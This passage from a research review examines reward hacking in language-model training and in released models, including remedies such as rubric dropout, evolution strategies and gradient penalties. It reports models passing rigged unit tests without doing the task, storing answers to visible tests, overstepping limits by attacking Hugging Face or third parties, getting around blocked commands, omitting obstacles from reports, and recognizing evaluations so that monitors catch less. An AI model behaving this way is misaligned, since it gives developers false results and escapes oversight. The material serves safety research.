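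Noise in preference labels is harder to average out because the reward model turns it into fixed errors. When *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) added 15 percent label noise to the training data of a 1.1-billion-parameter proxy, the gold reward fell for every algorithm tested.

### Gains from rewards that contain no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gain is unexpected because a coin-toss reward has J = 0, so training on it should achieve nothing on average. Gupta and Joshi, who report these figures, add that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

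One explanation for the gains is a side effect of the training algorithm. GRPO and similar algorithms usually limit how much an update can raise a token's probability, often to a factor of 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.1 can therefore rise only to 0.12, but the limit for a token at 0.9 would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Random updates may thus favour whatever the model already tends to write, which for this Qwen model includes reasoning in code. Other researchers calculate that the effect is too small to matter and attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy.

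Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain in the Qwen model and found little or no benefit, and sometimes harm, in a Llama model. It also found that a mismatch in prompt format probably made the untrained Qwen model look worse than it was. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorization in two Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo. On LiveMathBench, where the gain was marginal, accuracy improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

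Memorization may not fully explain the results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model on random rewards after replacing the maths questions with random tokens. The outcome depended strongly on whether the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem. The prompt can evidently elicit useful behaviour that some random updates then reinforce.

The dispute is unresolved, but it affects how to interpret any experiment with noisy rewards, because a policy's improvement under noise may be unrelated to the proxy. A run with purely random rewards, on problems newer than the model, would be a useful control.

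### Random errors and exploitable errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with errors that a policy can learn to trigger. They trained two models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and introduced one flaw at a time into an otherwise perfect checker. The table shows the share of new problems each trained model solved in one attempt.

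| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With "Certainly", the models added the word before mostly sound arithmetic. Nearly every answer then earned the full reward, so the reward could no longer drive improvement. With "python", they wrote something that looked like Python code and made up its output. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the damage. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results.

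Reward noise also averages out when the reward comes from a checker, so random noise would not have made the "python" exploit less rewarding than a correct answer. If the noise reverses a share e of all verdicts, correct answers and "python" answers both receive an average reward of 1 − e, and other wrong answers receive e. With e = 0.2, the averages are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The noise narrows the gap between the exploit and other wrong answers, which slows the spread of the exploit, but it slows the learning of correct answers equally.

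An additional experiment by Egashira and colleagues seems to contradict this. When the checker accepted wrong "python" answers only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 percent, the models stopped using the exploit and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

But this noise applied only to the exploit, cutting its average reward from 1 to 0.5 while correct answers still earned 1. A policy that can learn to answer correctly most of the time therefore gets more reward by doing so. A checker that always gave 0.5 for "python" answers would create the same incentive without randomness, but the researchers did not run that comparison. A developer who knew which answers to treat this way could also just reject them.

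### Dropping criteria at random

A more direct test would deliberately add noise to a proxy that policies do exploit, then track true performance. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Rubric Dropout*. Their proxy was a rubric of about 30 weighted criteria for each prompt. A cheap language model judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A stronger model from a different company served as the gold reward model, grading the policy's answers to a separate set of test questions every 20 steps.

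Without any remedy, the gold score of an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the proxy judge kept rising to 72 percent. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which met the criteria for structure but contained little information.

The remedy is adapted from dropout in neural networks. At each step, the reward omits a randomly chosen fraction f of the criteria, and all answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria. The table shows the results for f of about 50 percent. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

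| Policy and subject | Peak gold score, no dropout | Peak, dropout | Late gold score, no dropout | Late, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

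Dropout barely changed the peak scores but reduced the later decline. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have worked much better. With the largest policy, early stopping would have given a score of 67.5 on science questions, about 10 points above the dropout run's late average. Like several earlier remedies, dropout is mainly useful to someone who cannot tell when to stop training.

Some evidence suggests that dropout does more than slow training down. In the 8-billion-parameter runs, dropout stayed ahead throughout two passes over the data. It also had a higher gold score when proxy scores were nearly equal. At step 600 on science questions, the proxy judge accepted 89.5 percent of criteria without dropout and 88.3 percent with it, while the gold judge accepted 46.0 and 53.4 percent. However, both proxy scores were near their ceiling, where a policy can get much worse without its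 proxy score changing. The same comparison with the 4-billion-parameter policy showed no difference.

A bigger weakness is that nearly every figure comes from one run. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50 percent dropout, its late score was 23.1, compared with 26.2 the first time and 23.2 without dropout. That difference between two runs with the same settings is as large as any benefit they found in medicine. The science results are more convincing because all six dropout runs, at rates of 30 and 50 percent, finished 2.1 to 7.0 points ahead of those without dropout.

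If the benefit is real, it needs an explanation, because dropping criteria at random leaves the average reward signal unchanged apart from its scale. Yang and colleagues suggest that the noise is unevenly distributed. Let w be the weight of a criterion and δ the amount by which an answer beats its group's average on it. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an answer's advantage under independent dropout has

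mean = (1 − f) Σ wδ

variance = f(1 − f) Σ (wδ)²

Suppose one answer gains δ = 0.5 on only one criterion, with weight w = 4, while another gains 0.25 on each of eight criteria of weight 1. With f = 0.5, both have a mean advantage of 1, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first answer and 0.35 for the second. The policy therefore learns more slowly from an answer that is good in only one respect, though Yang and colleagues call this an intuition and not an established mechanism. This effect would not stop an exploit that satisfies many criteria at once, as a fixed template can.

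Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing, independent dropout at 50 percent removes all three only one time in eight. A variant that drops similar criteria together did better than independent dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain depends on which runs are compared, because independent dropout did better by 1.1 points in an earlier pair of runs in the same setting.

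### Perturbing the weights at random

Evolution strategies replace the usual gradient calculation with random changes to the weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise to the weights of each.
2. Score every copy's answers, and rescale the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
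3. Move the original weights by the average of the 30 noise vectors, each multiplied by its copy's score.

To test for reward hacking, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward only for matching the length of the shortest correct answer. They used two training prompts, including "Solve: 3 + 5 =", for which any single character earns as much reward as "8". They then measured reward and KL divergence on eight other prompts, with four runs per setting.

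| Method | KL weight | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| Evolution strategies, less noise | None | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| Evolution strategies, more noise | None | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

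With no KL penalty or a weak one, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Models trained with evolution strategies never did, and they reached a similar reward with about half the KL divergence of the best GRPO setting.

The averages exclude runs that hacked the reward, so the top two rows cover only the GRPO runs that didn't. The evidence for evolution strategies is also limited. None of the eight runs in the table hacked the reward, but if they are independent and equally likely to fail, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31 percent. The researchers also used KL divergence as a stand-in for the model's other abilities, so the comparison has no curve of true performance.

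Qiu and colleagues attribute this resistance to the smoothing effect derived earlier for weight noise, since a hack rarely has other good solutions near it. They acknowledge that there is no direct evidence for this yet.

Evolution strategies may have been less likely than GRPO to come across the exploit, which could also explain the result. GRPO samples 30 answers per prompt in each iteration, so a nonsense symbol that opens 1 percent of answers will appear in about a quarter of these groups, and training can then reinforce it. The perturbed copies in evolution strategies always write their most likely next token, so the symbol appears only if a perturbation makes it the top choice.

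Evolution strategies can be strong optimizers. On the number puzzle Countdown, they raised the same model's accuracy from 31.2 to 66.8 percent, while the best ordinary reinforcement-learning result was 55.1 percent. In *ESSAM*, Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026) object that this test used only 200 training examples and an unusual training procedure. On the standard GSM8K benchmark, they found that plain evolution strategies averaged 75.97 percent across models, compared with 78.34 percent for GRPO.

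They also argue that plain evolution strategies tend to drive a model towards sharp optima, the opposite of what Qiu and colleagues propose. They added a step that moves the weights in the direction of lower reward and computes the update from there, which raised the average to 78.27 percent. These results concern accuracy and generalization, so they do not settle whether evolution strategies resist reward hacking.

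### Penalizing steep gradients

If exploits are sharp peaks, a developer can steer away from them without random noise. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, subtract a penalty from the average proxy reward J(φ) of a policy with weights φ:

J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²

This J is unrelated to the checker's J above. The gradient ∇J shows how steeply the reward changes with the weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages climbing a smooth peak but does not lower its top, where the gradient is zero. In the earlier example, the steepest slopes are about 18 for the narrow exploit and 1.2 for the broad good solution. Squaring them gives penalties of about 331γ and 1.5γ.

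To apply the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, takes a small step along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. This perturbation is not random. The penalty increased the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, once with a rule that checked answers and format, and once with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer but was still easy to exploit. The table shows true accuracy after training.

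| Method | Rule, 0.5 billion | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the policies learned to raise the judge's scores with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger one finished far below its starting accuracy. The gradient penalty prevented this and beat the KL penalty by 12 points. The smaller model's figures are averages over three runs, but the larger model's have no stated spread.

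Early stopping would have saved some of the unregularized runs, since their accuracy under the judge peaked early. A test on general instructions is therefore more informative about the shape of the curve, because the researchers tuned each method's penalty strength and stopped every run early according to its win rate on the training prompts. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the win rate against reference answers was 44.2 percent without regularization, 52.8 percent with a KL penalty and 59.2 percent with the gradient penalty. With smaller policies, the gradient penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was less than 2 points. The same language model supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the test does not measure the effect of that model's biases.

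Ackermann and colleagues got a similar effect from reference resets, in which the KL penalty measures distance from a recent copy of the policy, replaced at regular intervals, instead of from the base policy. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts and used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to compare their summaries with reference summaries.

| Policy | Fixed KL penalty | Reference resets |
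|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, the best policy after i resets is the same as with a fixed penalty i times weaker. But when the researchers plotted gold score against KL for the smaller Pythia model, no fixed penalty matched the resets. This is good evidence that resets do more than weaken the penalty and give a higher gold score at the same KL. Between resets, the gradient rose sharply and then shrank, and as it shrank the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers. The researchers conclude that training long enough between resets lets the policy settle in flatter regions.

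The theory links flatness to accuracy by assuming that similar answers deserve similar true rewards. A proxy that scores two similar answers very differently must then be wrong about at least one of them. But the proof covers policies with continuous actions and normally distributed noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. The assumption about similar answers is also doubtful for maths, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

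They also warn that the penalty could steer a policy towards a maximum that is flat but wrong. The penalty might then cause reward hacking, and the small gradient would give false reassurance. They did not see this happen and know of no proxy with such a maximum, though the broad preference for long answers discussed earlier is a plausible candidate.

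## Released models: do stronger models and longer reasoning exploit proxies more?

Training experiments can isolate one remedy at a time, but most use small models. Released models are far stronger, and developers have trained many of them by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. If limited capacity protects against proxy exploitation, models should exploit proxies less when they are weaker, have had less reinforcement learning, or have a smaller reasoning budget. Researchers look for these patterns by giving models tasks with an exploitable check, usually a set of unit tests, and counting how often the models pass the check without doing the task.

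### Stronger and weaker models of one generation

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the company's reasoning models got better at exploiting flawed rewards as they became more capable. Wang and colleagues propose a general explanation: a reward compresses complicated goals into a simple score, and training pushes a capable model towards behaviour that scores higher than it should. In measurements across models, exploitation rises with capability less consistently than this explanation suggests.

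*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of two coding benchmarks so that no honest solution can pass. One version changes a single expected value, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The instructions tell models to follow the written description and to stop if a test is wrong, so every pass is an exploit. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the altered-value tasks based on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs that involve many files, but 2.9 percent of short programming problems altered in the same way. With contradictory tests on SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 54 percent of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent and o3 passed 49 percent. More capable models generally exploited the tests more often, but the newer Claude models did so less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

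*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. Agents built 30 complete programs, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked those features in combination. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models passed far fewer hidden tests than stronger models did.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two benchmarks count different things. On an impossible task,

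measured rate = P(model tries an exploit) × P(the exploit works)

If two models each try an exploit on half the tasks, and it works 80 percent of the time for the stronger model and 30 percent for the weaker one, their measured exploit rates are 40 and 15 percent. The stronger model appears more prone to exploiting, although both try equally often. In SpecBench, a flawed program that makes no attempt to exploit the tests also produces a gap between visible and hidden test results. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most of the gap came from features that failed to work together. A weaker model's larger gap therefore mainly reflects less skill, though it misleads a developer who sees only the visible tests just as much.

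*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured success and exploitation separately for 13 models. The tasks can be solved honestly or through shortcuts, such as copying an answer from a file the agent was not supposed to use. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
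| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 used exploits on the standard versions. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploit rate is only about 0.26. Something other than general ability must account for most of the variation. (The smallest rates are less precise than they look. Ten instances of six steps give 60 observations per kind of task, so a single exploit would be 1.7 percent, yet the paper lists rates as low as 0.3 percent.)

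Every model's exploit rate rose on the harder versions of Thaman's tasks, where the typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. In ImpossibleBench, however, Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The results probably differ because of how the benchmarks are designed. Thaman made honest work longer and left the shortcuts unchanged, so taking a shortcut saved more work. In ImpossibleBench honest work never succeeds, so a harder task mainly makes cheating more difficult.

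This complicates the case for using a weaker model, because more tasks will be hard for it and it may therefore be more likely to take shortcuts. In Thaman's results, however, the models that solved the fewest tasks had low exploit rates.

### More reinforcement learning

The evidence on reinforcement learning is more consistent. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open-weight models, each pair a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The eight settings included coding problems with one wrong test, a customer-service job in which the agent could withhold a feedback link from unhappy customers, and a sales job in which the agent could meet its quota only by logging invalid sales.

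The exploit rate rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent. The average rise was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that the rise was larger in coding because much of the training used coding tasks. Some of the increase also reflects greater competence, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to be able to exploit it.

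The two DeepSeek models that Thaman tested show a much larger difference. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained mainly on example answers after pretraining, had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same architecture and pretraining but was then trained with reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9 percent, about 23 times as high. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found an increase of only 56 percent from DeepSeek-V3 to R1, which is related to R1-Zero but had different post-training, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the tasks and on how the models were trained.

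Neither study tested models partway through reinforcement learning, so neither can show whether a shorter run would have kept most of the benefit with fewer exploits. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, describes a study that comes closer. OpenAI and Apollo Research tested how o3 behaved when human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences, and found that it increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed.

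### Longer reasoning and more attempts

A developer can also limit how long a finished model reasons before it acts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort was 2,480 tokens of reasoning and high effort was 16,000. All six models had a higher exploit rate at high effort. If effort made no difference and the models were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 64 times.

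The effect was weak, though. The error bars overlapped for three of the six models, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. In the sales job, extra reasoning lowered the Claude models' rates and raised those of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers turned reasoning off, the two Claude models had their highest rates or tied for the highest. Reasoning can help a model find an exploit or reconsider one, so limiting reasoning is an unreliable remedy.

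In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions with feedback slightly raised the models' average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, from 33 to 38 percent. In SpecBench, longer search did not reliably close the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests, and sometimes widened it.

One SpecBench run shows how search can discard a better solution. An agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97 percent of them but none of the hidden tests. The search procedure kept the second program because it selected on the visible score. Stopping earlier would have saved the genuine compiler, but the visible score gave no indication that the search should stop.

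### Newer models with lower rates

A benchmark that the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December suggests that capability alone does not determine how often models exploit proxies, and that the strongest models of late 2026 do not have the highest rates. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward in 0.8 percent of cases across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 4.1 percent. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9 percent) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 percent).

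Even the low exploit rates matter for agents that work all day. An agent that has 100 independent opportunities for an exploit, and a 0.8 percent chance of taking each, has a 55 percent chance of taking at least one.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) reports a higher rate than those above. Researchers planted optional shortcuts in small machine-learning tasks and classified 57.1 percent of runs by seven frontier agents as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

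OpenAI's own tests show large improvements between some successive models. Rogero reports that in June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its suite of software tasks than any other public model it had tested. In July, OpenAI models attacked the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests. OpenAI then used that incident to build an evaluation of whether a model oversteps its limits when a task is hard or impossible. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reported that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its limits in 48 percent of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour.

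A test by the UK's AI Security Institute ranked the same two models in the opposite order. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, the institute simulated cybersecurity tasks and checked whether models would attack third parties outside the authorized scope. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell substantially when it was told that anything not listed was out of scope. Both tests measure overstepping in general, not just exploitation of a score, and together they suggest that the improvement does not extend to every kind of task.

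Later versions did not improve steadily either. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI cancelled the release because the model was more deceptive than its predecessors and acted without permission. The company planned to keep the same base model for later GPT-6 versions, so the problem probably lay in the later training rather than the model's size.

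GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, which found results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment evaluations. But the new model more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing evaluations, so Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

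### Why these comparisons cannot isolate capacity

A newer model usually differs from its predecessor in size, training data, amount of reinforcement learning and safety training. If its exploit rate falls, the rate alone doesn't show whether better rewards outweighed the effect of greater capacity or greater capacity itself helped.

Model families also differ in how readily they exploit tests, for reasons that have little to do with strength. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen 3 models learned to exploit the tests very slowly unless explicitly asked to look for exploits, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models generalized this behavior from one problem to another much more readily.

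Instructions can affect cheating more than the choice of model does. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 percent under one prompt to 1 percent under the strictest, which told it to stop and report a flawed test. Forbidding cheating may achieve much less. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, the rate was still 80 percent with "Please do not cheat" added to the prompt. The software around the model also matters. Zhong and colleagues generally saw more cheating when agents had a fuller set of tools. BAITBENCH ran each model in either its own developer's coding tool or another one, which makes its comparisons between models harder to interpret.

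Exploitation can also distort measurements of a model's strength. Rogero cites an analysis by the coding company Cursor, which used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The auditing model classified 63 percent of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of deriving one. If exploits raise benchmark scores, models that exploit more will look stronger, so strength and exploitation will appear correlated even if neither causes the other.

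Some exploits are harder to detect than others, so measured rates can differ between models that exploit equally often. In Thaman's study, 72 percent of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale, so monitoring the reasoning could miss the other 28 percent. Zhong and colleagues tested two Claude models as monitors, and they caught 86 to 89 percent of cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks. If two models each exploited the check in 20 percent of runs, and a monitor caught 89 percent of one model's exploits and 42 percent of the other's, their measured rates would be 17.8 and 8.4 percent.

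This problem may grow with newer models. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra system card that evaluation awareness limits what can be concluded from its alignment results, and reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Hidden tests don't require reading a model's reasoning, but a model that recognizes an evaluation may still behave differently outside it.

### What developers limit in practice

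Ackermann and colleagues note that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped the KL penalty, which limits optimization, for tasks with rule-based rewards because it slows training and may not improve performance. Dropping it is easier to justify for these tasks than with a learned reward model, because a rule that compares a final answer with the correct one does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from its base, while a reward model often does.

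Unit tests fall somewhere in between, because they are rules but leave much of the intended behaviour unchecked. A KL penalty would be weak protection against exploiting them, since a policy can make a rare exploit much more common with little increase in KL divergence.

Developers have put more effort into changing the reward and the environment. OpenAI planned to respond to the failure of GPT-6.1 Astra with reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. The company also monitors GPT-6 Astra whenever it uses tools in external deployment, which takes significant computing power. Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some commands that agents used to find existing solutions, but Rogero reports that the agents then tried to get around the block with other commands.

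Thaman cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without weakening the model, by combining stricter grading, restricted file access, randomized intermediate results and checks on each step. Task success fell from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Giving the agent a way to stop can also work better than limiting its attempts. Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task for a human. This cut cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, with a fairly small loss on ordinary tasks, but it reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that the effect of a fallback option varied by model. It strongly reduced exploitation by OpenAI and xAI models, but had no effect on exploitation by the others or slightly increased it.

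Limiting submissions reduces cheating but also prevents some legitimate passes. In ImpossibleBench, the extra submissions that raised cheating by 5 percentage points also raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 percent. If 50 of 1,000 tasks had contradictory tests and the rest were sound, allowing only one submission would prevent about 2 or 3 exploits and lose about 28 passes on sound tasks. The limit would be worthwhile only if an undetected exploit did more than ten times as much harm as an unfinished task. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered performance on the ordinary tasks.

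It is harder to calculate how much performance is lost by using less reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved 3.4 percentage points more of Thaman's tasks than DeepSeek-V3, but a run can count as both a success and an exploit. R1-Zero's rate of success without exploits could therefore be anywhere from 67.3 to 81.2 percent, compared with 77.2 to 77.8 percent for V3. On these tasks, choosing the less heavily optimized model might have lowered the rate of success without exploits a little, or raised it. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than both, with 88.5 percent success and no exploits on the standard tasks, so a low exploit rate did not require a weak model.
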